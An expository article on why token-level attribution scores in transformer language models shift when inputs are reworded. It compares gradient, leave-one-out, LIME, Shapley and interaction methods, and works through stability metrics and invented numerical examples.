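# Instability of token-level attributions in transformer language models

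## What token attributions are and how their stability is measured

A token attribution is a list of scores, one for each piece of a language model's input text, measuring how much that piece contributed to some output. For example, if a model that sorts customer messages sends one to the complaints desk, an attribution for that decision might give "refund" a score of 0.40 and "please" a score of 0.05. Developers use these scores to work out why a model made a mistake, or whether it relies on something it should ignore, such as a person's sex. Companies also show them to auditors as the reason for a decision.

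The scores can change when somebody rewords the message, even if the model's answer stays the same. The model may now rely on different words, in which case the scores should differ, and the change is a discovery about the model. Or the model may work much as it did before, and the change in scores is a defect of the method. The two lists of scores alone are not enough to tell which happened.

### From a text to a number

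Transformers are neural networks in which each layer lets a position in the text draw on other positions. They work on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, from the newsletter mindfulmodeler, uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" are each split in two. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long vector of numbers learned in training, and all its later computation uses vectors. One can therefore take a derivative with respect to an embedding, but not with respect to a word.

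At the far end the model produces a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 of them for OpenAI's GPT-5). The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_v=\frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

In the Krusty Krab example, the most likely next token is "No", with a log probability of about −1.02, or a probability of about 36%. Decoder models such as Llama generate an answer by choosing a token, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Encoder models such as BERT process a text in both directions at once and usually end in a small classifier that gives a probability for each label.

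An attribution explains one chosen number, the target, written $f(x)$ for input $x$. For a classifier, the natural choice is the probability of the predicted label. Decoder models can also be used as classifiers. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put each text into a fixed prompt and read the probabilities of the label words from the next-token distribution.

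Longer answers leave more room for choice. One can take the log probability of the whole answer $y$, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

One can also explain each token of the answer separately, which produces 48 scores for eight input tokens and a six-token answer. A third option is to compare texts. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses "scalarizer" for a function that turns generated text into a number. It tries log probability as well as BERTScore and BARTScore, two automatic measures of how well one text matches another.

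The choice of target does not always change how words are ranked. Removing words one at a time gives the same ranking whether one records the fall in probability or in log probability, because taking a logarithm preserves order. Using the label's logit can change the ranking, because the label's probability also depends on the logits of rival labels. A word whose only effect is to lower a rival's logit scores high when the target is the probability, but zero when the target is the label's own logit.

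### How the methods compute the scores

Let the text have tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$. Gradient saliency is the length of the derivative of the target with respect to a token's embedding:

$$s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert_2$$

It is large where a tiny nudge to the embedding would change the target a lot. One forward run of the model and one backward run give the scores of all tokens together, so nothing is cheaper. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, use this form and, beside it, gradient times input:

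$$s_i=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\top}e_i$$

The cost is the same, but the score can be negative, which a length cannot.

Both have a known weakness. Where the target has flattened out, the derivative is close to zero even for tokens that matter. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, presents integrated gradients as the remedy. One picks a neutral baseline input with embeddings $e'$, walks in a straight line from there to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

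$$s_i=(e_i-e_i')^{\top}\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(e)-f(e')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over steps approximates the integral, which takes roughly 50 to 300 passes through the model, according to the notes. The baseline can be all zeros, padding tokens, a mask token or an average embedding, and according to the notes this choice can change the scores dramatically.

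Leave-one-out needs no derivatives. It removes a token (or a word) and records the change:

$$s_i=f(x)-f(x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, and scoring every token in a text of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ runs of the model. Removing a token leaves a gap in the sentence, and such sentences may be rare in the model's training data. Some researchers therefore replace the token with a mask token or a plausible substitute, and each variant gives somewhat different scores.

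LIME removes many tokens at once. It makes a large number of copies of the text, each with a random selection of tokens masked, runs the model on all of them, and fits a linear model to the results. Let $z_i$ be 1 if a copy keeps token $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $x_z$ be the corresponding text. LIME chooses an intercept $b$ and weights $w_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_z\pi(z)\Big(f(x_z)-b-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

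where $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weight $w_i$ is the score of token $i$. The user decides how many copies to make, and since the selection is random, two runs on one text give two different sets of scores.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty text one at a time, in some order, and writing down how much the target changes as each arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. As a sum over subsets $S$ of the other tokens, with $f(S)$ the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present, it reads

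$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the full set of $n$ tokens.

The Shapley value and leave-one-out can give different scores for the same word, and both can be correct statements about the model. In an invented example, a film review contains the words "awful" and "terrible", and a model gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.5 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives both words zero, because removing either one changes nothing. The Shapley value gives each word 0.2, because the word added first raises the probability by 0.4, the second adds nothing, and each word comes first in half of the possible orders.

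Computing exact Shapley values requires the target for every subset of tokens, which means 1,048,576 runs for 20 tokens. The usual alternative is to estimate them by sampling. This involves adding the tokens one at a time in a random order, recording how much each one changes the target, repeating with new random orders, and averaging the changes for each token. With 50 orders and 20 tokens, this takes 952 runs. The error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it requires four times as many orders. For a single output token, mindfulmodeler estimates at least a couple of hundred calls to the model.

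| Method | Needs the model's internals | Model runs for a text of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | yes | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | yes | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | yes | about 50–300, each with a backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | no | 21 |
| LIME | no | one per masked copy, often hundreds or more |
| Shapley value, exact | no | 1,048,576 |
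| Shapley value, 50 sampled orders | no | 952 |

The first three methods need access to the embeddings and backpropagation through the model, so in practice they work only on models whose weights the user holds. The others need only output probabilities, but providers of closed models do not always supply them. According to mindfulmodeler, GPT-5 and Claude return no log probabilities, and some other models return only the top few. In these cases one can still record whether the most likely token changes, but the resulting attribution is much rougher. For open models, software automates most of the work. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani and Yang, 2023) describes how Captum, an open-source library that already included integrated gradients and LIME, was extended to support large generative models.

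It would be a mistake to think of these formulas as better and worse estimates of a single underlying importance. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make the point precise. Let $I$ be a random change to the input and $\Phi$ the vector of scores. Their infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that actually occurs:

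$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

If $I$ is a vanishingly small change to one input feature at a time, the gradient minimises this quantity. If $I$ switches one feature off completely, the minimiser multiplied by the input is the leave-one-out attribution. If $I$ switches off subsets of features with a particular weighting, the same product is the Shapley value. Two methods can therefore give different attributions for the same text even when both work correctly. Stability is narrower and concerns one method applied to one model on two texts.

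### Why anyone asks for stability

The general argument comes from statistics, where Yu and Kumbier (2019) propose in *Veridical Data Science* that a result from data should be trusted only if it stays acceptably consistent under appropriate changes to the data or the model. They reason that every analysis involves choices another competent person might have made differently, such as how to clean the data or which algorithm to fit. If the conclusion doesn't hold under one of those alternatives, it depended partly on the choice. They consider a change to the data appropriate if it imitates a process that could have produced the data but didn't.

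A message can often be reworded without changing its meaning. A customer who wrote "refund please" could have made the same complaint by writing "please refund me". Suppose a clerk concludes from an attribution that the model sent the message to the complaints desk because of the word "refund". If the model sends the reworded message to the same desk, but the attribution now ranks "broken" as the most important word, the clerk's conclusion held only for the original wording. The clerk presumably wanted to know how the model handles complaints in general.

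Yu and Kumbier say that a claim of stability must specify the result under test, the set of changes, and the measure of how far the result moved. (They call the result under test a "target", a word that has another meaning here.) One of their own examples of a result is the saliency map of an image network. Choosing appropriate changes is a human judgement, and they want analysts to justify it in writing so that others can dispute it. They also call for a threshold that is meaningful in the field concerned. The attribution literature does not always meet these conditions. For example, "LIME is unstable" meets none of them if it is stated without the changes, measure or threshold used. A later restatement, *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025), also advises running stability checks as often as resources allow and documenting each one.

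Under the principle, a reader should withhold trust from an attribution that fails the test, but the failure does not show what went wrong. The method may be erratic, or it may be sound and the model may really handle the two phrasings differently. Yu and Kumbier's framework does not particularly need to distinguish these cases.

### Stable scores can be wrong, and faithful scores can move

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model relied on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They also say many researchers implicitly assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this is true, a faithful attribution has to be stable, because similar inputs with similar outputs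 must get similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption as current practice and do not defend it.

That stability is no proof of faithfulness is easy to see. A program that gives every token the same score, whatever the model does, never changes its explanation. Yeh and colleagues measure sensitivity as the largest change in the scores within a radius $r$ of the input,

$$\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\rVert$$

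and observe that such a constant explanation is the optimum, with a sensitivity of exactly zero and no content. Real methods can fail in a milder version of this way. The notes from Bau Lab recount tests by Adebayo and colleagues in which guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, gave similar-looking pictures for a trained network and for one with random weights. Those pictures were stable because they had little to do with what the network had learned.

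Yin and colleagues trained BERT to tell world news from business news and scored several attribution methods on 200 texts for comprehensiveness and stability. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output score falls when the tokens that an attribution ranks highest are deleted. Stability is the rank correlation between the attribution scores before and after words are replaced with synonyms. The best method on either measure scored well below the best on the other. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.461, but a stability of only 0.115, while gradient saliency had a comprehensiveness of 0.251 and a stability of 0.843.

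The stability figures describe the worst synonym substitution that a search could find, which is why random scores get −0.392 rather than something near zero. LIME's sampling noise presumably gives the search more variation to exploit. The comprehensiveness figure is biased towards LIME, because LIME itself works by masking tokens. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how strong this kind of bias is. It compared leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE using tests that alter the most (or least) important words and measure the effect on the prediction. Leave-one-out scored highest when the test deleted words, with 0.541 against 0.477 and 0.466. Marg scored highest when the test replaced words with likely substitutes, as Marg does, and HEDGE scored highest when the test padded the unimportant words, as HEDGE does. A removal test therefore measures how closely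 two attribution methods resemble each other, and whether it also measures faithfulness is a separate question.

Ju and colleagues also show the opposite case, in which a faithful explanation changes while the prediction stays the same. They built a two-stage model whose reliance on words is visible without an attribution method. An extractor picks about 20% of the words in a film review, and a classifier labels the review positive or negative from those words alone. They then searched for synonym substitutions that kept the label but changed the extractor's selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of the reviews had a rewording for which the extractor picked no word in common with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% changed, the share was 50.5%.

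An attribution that accurately reflected the classifier's evidence would have had to change completely in those cases, and a stability test would have scored it lower for changing. The percentages do not carry over to other models, because the search targeted bad cases and few models have to discard four fifths of their input before deciding. The extractor also processes the whole review, so the selected words do not fully explain the decision. But the experiment refutes the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg described, at least in the loose form in which "similar decisions" means "the same label". Ju and colleagues note that in a task with two labels, even completely random reasoning would give the same label half the time.

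### What a fair comparison needs

For images, one can shrink the radius $r$ until the change is invisible. Words are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so studies of text have to use edits. The edit should be output-preserving, meaning that the model gives the same answer afterwards. Otherwise the scores before and after explain different answers, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. For generated text, *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures how often a model keeps its answer by generating a response to each of $k$ paraphrases and taking the share of the most common one. It uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, so that random sampling can't cause differences between answers. If eight of ten paraphrases produce the same answer, only those eight can be used to compare attributions for that answer. The attributions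 must also explain the same target, such as the log probability of the same answer string under both prompts.

Requiring the model to give the same answer before and after an edit can be a weak condition. Suppose an edit lowers a label's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the predicted label, and the baseline probability is 0.5. Integrated gradients must distribute 0.45 among the tokens before the edit and 0.05 after it, so the total of the scores shrinks by a factor of nine. Yin and colleagues therefore cap the change in the output score as well as the number of words replaced. Capping the score change makes it more likely that the model processed both inputs the same way, but does not guarantee it, because different evidence can lead to equal confidence.

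Measuring stability also requires deciding which scores to compare before and after an edit. If the edit only swaps a word for a synonym, scores can be matched by position, with the two synonyms treated as the same word, as Ju and colleagues do. This no longer works once an edit deletes or moves words. Zhang and colleagues describe checking whether the most important word changes, but their formula, taken literally, compares the position of the top word before the edit with the position of the top word after it. Deleting the first word of a sentence lowers every later position by one, so the formula counts a change even if the same word stays on top. Their edits included deletion and shuffling, so it matters whether their code matched words or positions.

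"Refund" may be one token and "reimbursement" two or three, so the scores of a word's tokens must be combined before the two versions of a text can be compared. Words that appear in only one version also need a rule. Dropping them hides some of the change in attribution. Counting them as zero in the version where they are missing captures all of the change, but adds some that only reflects the difference in vocabulary.

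The last quantity to measure is the noise floor, which is how much the scores differ when the method is repeated on unchanged text. For gradient methods and leave-one-out, it is practically zero if the model runs deterministically. For LIME and sampled Shapley values, it can be high. Suppose a word's contribution varies between sampled orders with a standard deviation of 0.3, the top two words have true scores of 0.40 and 0.30, and their errors are independent. With ten orders, two runs on the same text would disagree about which of the two words ranks higher roughly 35% of the time. With fifty orders, they would disagree about 9% of the time. If a researcher used ten orders and found a new top word in 40% of paraphrases, sampling noise could therefore account for most of those changes.

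Fixing the random seed hides the sampling error without removing it. A second run on the same text matches the first exactly, so the floor appears to be zero. But a reworded text usually has a different number of tokens, so the same seed masks different parts of the text, and the sampling error looks like an effect of the edit. Measuring the floor therefore requires several seeds. Subtracting it from the measured change corrects the error only roughly, because a random flip can also undo one that the edit caused. Averaging over more samples until the floor is low is cleaner but takes more compute.

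Explanations can vary when a model is retrained, as well as when its input is reworded. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert study how explanations differ between equally accurate copies of a model trained with different random seeds. Comparisons that test rewording use the same model throughout.

### One rewording, several verdicts

Suppose all of that is in order. A customer's message reads "The screen arrived late and broken, refund please", and the reworded version reads "Please refund, broken screen, arrived late". The model sends both to the complaints desk with equal confidence. Both versions contain the five words that matter, the remaining words score zero, and the method is deterministic. The scores are invented:

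| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| broken | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| late | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| screen | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| please | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The top word changed from "refund" to "broken". The flip rate is the share of texts in which the top word changes, and this text counts as a full failure.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for an identical order, and with $d_i$ for the number of places that word $i$ has moved, it is

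$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

"Refund" falls two places, "screen" climbs two, "broken" and "late" move one each, and "please" stays last. The squared rank differences add up to 10, so $\rho=1-60/120=0.5$. With only five words, this moderate correlation is weak evidence of any agreement, since 27 of the 120 possible orders would give a $\rho$ at least as high.

Top-k overlap ignores the order of words within the top $k$. The top three words were "refund", "broken" and "late", and they are now "broken", "screen" and "refund". The two groups share two words out of four distinct words, so their Jaccard overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Some would instead divide the two shared words by the three in each group, which gives 0.67. The Jaccard overlap also depends heavily on $k$. It is 0 for the top word alone, 0.33 for the top two, 0.5 for the top three and 1 for the top four. An overlap of 0.5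 is a poor result for so short a text, because two random rankings of five words have an average top-three overlap of 0.46.

Another measure is the share of the total score that moves between tokens. "Refund" lost 0.20, while "screen" gained 0.15 and "broken" gained 0.05, so 20% of the total moved, which most people would call fairly stable. This measure needs scores that add up to the same total. If some scores are negative, or if the total changes with the model's confidence, one has to take absolute values and rescale first, which is another choice that affects the result.

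The rule for matching words between versions can also change the figures. Suppose the customer writes "money back" where the second version has "refund", with attributions of 0.12 for "money" and 0.08 for "back". Matching the phrase to "refund" still gives a shift of 20% of the total attribution. The shift is 40% if only identical words count as matches, even with the same model and attribution method.

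Each measure also misses some kind of change. Bogaert and colleagues showed this for two measures in their setting by constructing pairs of explanations. Adding a constant to every score in one explanation and subtracting it from every score in the other does not change the ordinary correlation with the average explanation. Swapping scores between words, so that the two explanations disagree about which words matter, does not change the signal-to-noise ratio. They chose correlation for broad comparisons, together with box plots of the individual words, and state that no single measure covers everything. Researchers who search for adversarial rewordings have also disagreed about which similarity measure is fair.

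Zhang and colleagues chose the flip rate as their main measure because many interfaces highlight the most important word, and they added top-5 overlap because the flip rate is coarse. This seems sensible, since the effect of a rewording on users depends on what the interface shows. If the clerk at the complaints desk sees only one highlighted word, that word changes after the rewording, but if all five words are shaded by score, the shading looks much the same, with "refund" somewhat paler and "screen" somewhat darker.

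## Why scores can move while the output stays the same

An output-preserving edit holds one number fixed. If a model gives the complaints desk a probability of 0.90 before somebody rewords the message and 0.90 afterwards, the target has the same value at two inputs. But no attribution method works from that value alone. Gradient saliency depends on the slope of the target at the input, integrated gradients on its slopes along a path, and leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value on its values for texts with pieces missing. For leave-one-out, with $x$ the original text and $x'$ the reworded one, a word's score changes by

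$$s_i(x')-s_i(x)=\big[f(x')-f(x)\big]-\big[f(x'_{-i})-f(x_{-i})\big]$$

The edit keeps the first bracket near zero but does not constrain the second. An exact Shapley value depends on the target's value for every subset of the tokens, and the edit fixes only the value for the full text.

The scores can therefore change while the output stays the same. Functions with two or three inputs are enough to show how, and in several of these examples the model's rule also stays the same.

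### Equal outputs with different slopes

Let the target be $f(x)=x$, where $x$ is a single number, and add a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$. The ripple never changes the value by more than 0.01, but its slope is $10\cos(1000x)$, which can be as large as 10. At $x=0$, the slope of the sum is 11. At $x=0.00314$, the slope is −9, although the output has risen by only 0.003. If these two inputs stood for two wordings, the sign of the gradient would suggest that increasing the input raises the output in one wording and lowers it in the other.

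For two wordings with representations $h_0$ and $h_1$ of the same size, and $\Delta h=h_1-h_0$, the change in the gradient is

$$\nabla f(h_1)-\nabla f(h_0)=\left(\int_0^1 H(h_0+t\,\Delta h)\,dt\right)\Delta h\;\approx\;H(h_0)\,\Delta h$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the function curves. A large change therefore needs some combination of distance and curvature. In the example the distance is tiny, but the second derivative reaches 10,000. (The approximation on the right is only safe for very small steps. At $x=0$ the ripple's second derivative is zero, so the approximation predicts no change in slope, and the true change is −20.)

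Even without ripples this sharp, every classifier that ends in a softmax has a milder kind of curvature. With two labels and $z$ for the difference between their logits, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)\nabla z$. If a rewording raises $p$ from 0.95 to 0.99 and leaves $\nabla z$ unchanged, every saliency score shrinks by a factor of 4.8. The ranking of the words stays the same, so the flip rate is zero, but the raw scores change a lot. Using the logit difference as the target instead of the probability removes this effect.

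Averaging the slopes along a path, as integrated gradients does, smooths out some ripples. With one input it smooths out all of them, because completeness requires the score to equal $f(x)-f(0)$, but with two inputs it can fail completely. An example is $f=0.01\sin(1000(x_1-x_2))$ with a zero baseline. At $x_1=x_2=1$ the output is 0, but the slopes are 10 and −10 along the whole path, so the scores are 10 and −10. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.00314 leaves the output at 0, but each slope now averages to 0 along the path, so both scores become 0.

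Leave-one-out and the Shapley value don't have this problem because they use differences between values of the target, and a ripple of height 0.01 can change such a difference by at most 0.02. In all these ripple examples, the model responds to any sizeable change in the input just as it would without the ripple. The gradient correctly measures the response to infinitesimal changes, but rewording the input always makes a larger change.

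### How far apart two wordings lie inside a model

The distance $\Delta h$ is something one can measure. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, did so for 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 prompt templates that all ask for the same thing, such as "Please answer the following question", and compared the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. With $\pi(y\mid h)$ for the probability of the correct answer token, a first-order Taylor expansion followed by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

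$$|\Delta\log\pi(y\mid h)|\;\lesssim\;\lVert\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

If either factor on the right were close to zero, the two prompts would produce nearly the same log probability. In Llama3.2-3B, on questions from the ARC Challenge dataset, $\lVert\Delta h\rVert$ instead grows from close to 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrinks with depth, but too slowly to offset this growth, and the product tends to rise in all 11 models. Liu and Chu interpret this as language models dispersing prompts with the same meaning, in contrast to an image classifier, where pictures of the same class mostly move closer together through the network.

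The contrast between the image classifier and the language models is weaker than it looks, because the distances were measured differently. The image classifier's vectors were all scaled to length one first, while the distances for the language models appear to use the raw vectors, which usually get longer with depth. Two vectors move apart as they get longer, even if the angle between them stays the same. The inequality also leaves out the higher-order terms of the expansion, which are negligible only if $\Delta h$ is small. At the crest of the ripple described above, the slope is zero, so the inequality allows no change, yet the nearest trough is 0.02 lower.

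Liu and Chu tested this more directly by running the model on one prompt, replacing its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from a second prompt, and letting the computation continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the average gap in log probability between two prompts was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth reduced the gap to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73 respectively. Some of this reduction is expected, because a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can differ. Still, the gap shrank at every depth tested in every model, so the distance between representations contributes to the difference in output.

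They also measured how much of the variation in the next token's logit came from the template and how much from the question. The template explained more in every model except GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, the two smallest. This is surprising for a test of knowledge, but part of the template's share probably arises because the "same-meaning" templates are not fully interchangeable. Some end in "Answer:" or ask for a reply of A, B, C or D, while others stop after the last option, where a line break may be a more natural next token than a letter.

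Among smaller edits, typing errors generally moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to typing errors changing how words split into tokens more than the other edits do.

None of these results measures attributions. The bound concerns the output and contains the gradient at only one prompt. Describing how the gradient changes between prompts would require the Hessian, which Liu and Chu leave to future work. They also did not restrict the comparison to pairs of prompts that give the same answer, and the largest model has 4 billion parameters. Their measurements do suggest that $\Delta h$ is often large in such models even for harmless changes of wording, so the fact that two prompts mean the same thing is weak evidence that their gradients are similar.

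### Evidence stated twice

People repeat themselves, and a paraphrase may say once what the original said twice. Let $a$ be 1 if a text contains a piece of evidence and $b$ be 1 if it contains the same evidence again, and let

$$f=a+b-ab$$

so that $f$ is 1 if the evidence appears at all. The partial derivatives are $1-b$ and $1-a$. With the evidence stated once, every method agrees. With it stated twice, the output is the same and the scores are not:

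| Method | Stated once: score of the evidence | Stated twice: score of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 |
| LIME, all masked copies weighted equally | 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose the text also contains an unrelated word that adds 0.7 to the target. This word ranks below the evidence when the evidence appears once, but above both copies when it appears twice. Although the output is 1.7 in both cases, a stability test based on the flip rate counts this change in ranking as a failure under all five methods.

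The model's rule has not changed, and the scores are all correct. They changed because the text now contains a second copy of the evidence, and either copy alone is enough to produce the same output. Deleting both copies lowers the target by 1, so the model still uses this evidence even though leave-one-out gives each copy a score of zero. Adding the two copies' scores recovers the original 1 for the Shapley value and integrated gradients, but gives zero for the gradient and leave-one-out.

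Adding up the scores of redundant tokens also requires knowing which tokens are redundant. This is easy if a prompt contains the same retrieved passage twice. It is much harder if either "broken" or "refund" is enough for the model to produce the same label, because the two words are not synonyms.

### A word cut into pieces

Scores can also move when the model needs words jointly, which is the opposite of redundancy. If the model gives its label only when words $A$ and $B$ both occur, then $f=AB$. Whichever word is added second raises $f$ from 0 to 1, and each word is second in half of the orders, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2. Now suppose somebody misspells $A$ or uses a rarer synonym, and the tokenizer splits it into two pieces that the model needs together. Then $f=A_1A_2B$. The last of the three tokens to be added raises $f$ from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/3. The two pieces of $A$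 now total 2/3, twice the score of $B$, although the two words were tied before the split.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same figures. Leave-one-out gives each token a score of 1, so the score for $A$ rises from 1 to 2 if we add the scores of its pieces and stays at 1 if we take their maximum.

Splitting a word can also lower its score. If $A$ and $B$ are alternatives, as in the previous example, each starts with a score of 1/2. If $A$ is then split into two pieces that only count together, $B$ adds the payoff unless both pieces come before it. Both pieces come before $B$ in one third of the orders, so $B$'s score rises to 2/3 and the pieces of $A$ share the remaining 1/3.

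This effect also occurs in weighted voting. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies how much a player can change their power by splitting their votes among several identities. It gives upper and lower bounds on this change for the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting. The arithmetic is the same when a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens.

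Treating each whole word as one player, and adding or removing its pieces together, restores $A$ to 1/2 in both examples. This fix works only when the rewording replaces a word with a single word, so it does not cover a change from "refund" to "money back".

### Scores for combinations of words

The previous examples have something in common. In each of the functions below the target is 0 without the words $a$ and $b$ and 1 with both, and the Shapley value of each word is 1/2:

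| Function | Target after removing one word | Shapley value of each word | Pair coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b-ab$ (either word is enough) | 1 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| $(a+b)/2$ (each word adds half) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $ab$ (the model needs both) | 0 | 1/2 | +1/4 |

A rewording could take a text from any row to any other without changing the output or a single Shapley value, although the model would react very differently to the loss of a word. The last column tells the rows apart. It comes from a Fourier transform of the target over all subsets of words,

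$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S)$$

where $f(S)$ is the target when only the words in $S$ are present. $F(T)$ measures an effect that belongs to the group $T$ as a whole. The single-word coefficients are −1/4 in all three rows, so only the pair coefficient differs. It is negative for redundancy and positive for joint need.

There are $2^n$ such coefficients, and older methods for computing interactions become impractical at around 20 inputs. SPEX (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) can handle about 1,000 by assuming that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses masks so that the Fourier transform of the outputs gives sums of many coefficients, with at most one large coefficient in most sums. It then shifts the masks. Each shift flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words belong to that coefficient's group, and an error-correcting code (the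 kind that repairs garbled messages) recovers the group from the pattern of signs.

The main example for SPEX is a review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" is not praise on its own. SPEX assigns the effect to the pair. Rewriting the sentence as "Her acting always impresses" removes both words, so their individual scores have nothing to be compared with, while the pair has an obvious counterpart in "always". In an image of a dog with a basketball, SPEX found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, meaning that their joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

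This method takes tens of thousands of model runs per text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number about tenfold. It relies on the observation that when a large group has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the sets obtained by dropping one member from an important group were also important. Decision trees are good at learning such functions, so ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked copies of the input, fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs, and computes the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the fitted trees.

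Butler and colleagues tested how well ProxySPEX predicts the model's output on masked copies it had not used. Across four datasets, it was on average about 15% to 25% more accurate than LASSO, a sparse linear model with one weight per word, and the gap widened as both methods received more copies. More data eventually stops helping a linear model. For example, the best linear fit to the four values of $a+b-ab$ leaves a third of their variance unexplained, however many samples it uses.

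The experiments in both papers explain one wording at a time, so they don't show whether interaction scores are more stable under rewording. The explanation for $a+b-ab$ does change when the second copy appears, but the new pair coefficient identifies the two words as substitutes. Kang and colleagues concede that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes a sharper criticism of how they checked SPEX against human judgement. The annotators had marked a flat set of supporting facts, which is poor ground truth for claims about how those facts combine.

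### Texts unlike the training data

SPEX, LIME, leave-one-out and the Shapley value all depend on how the model responds to text with words removed or masked. Like the invented functions above, a real model returns a number for every subset of words, but its training may have done little to determine that number.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple case. BERT is trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative, and each prediction is explained by replacing the word with a mask token. A word's score is the model's output for the word minus its output for a lone mask token. The dictionary contains no mask token, so the output for the mask token depends largely on the starting weights, the training settings and the random seed. Two equally accurate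 copies of the classifier might both give "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, while one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.8. The score for "dreadful" would then be 0.45 in the first copy and 0.15 in the second.

The drop after masking is a fact about the particular model that was trained, and Hase and colleagues do not say that such a score is false. They object that it partly reflects accidents of training, when people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

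The method used to remove a word also matters. In one experiment, researchers trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five different ways, and compared accuracy. Because the removed tokens were the same each time, any difference came from the method. Using a mask token, or blocking the model's attention to the removed positions, reduced accuracy the least. For BERT on film-review sentences, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using a mask token. Sampling plausible substitutes from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

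These experiments are relevant to the second bracket of the opening formula, although they do not involve rewording. Training pushes the model to give "refund please" and "please refund me" the same label, but it puts no comparable pressure on the model's output for what remains of each message once "refund" is removed. The model's outputs can therefore differ with the word removed even when they match for the full messages.

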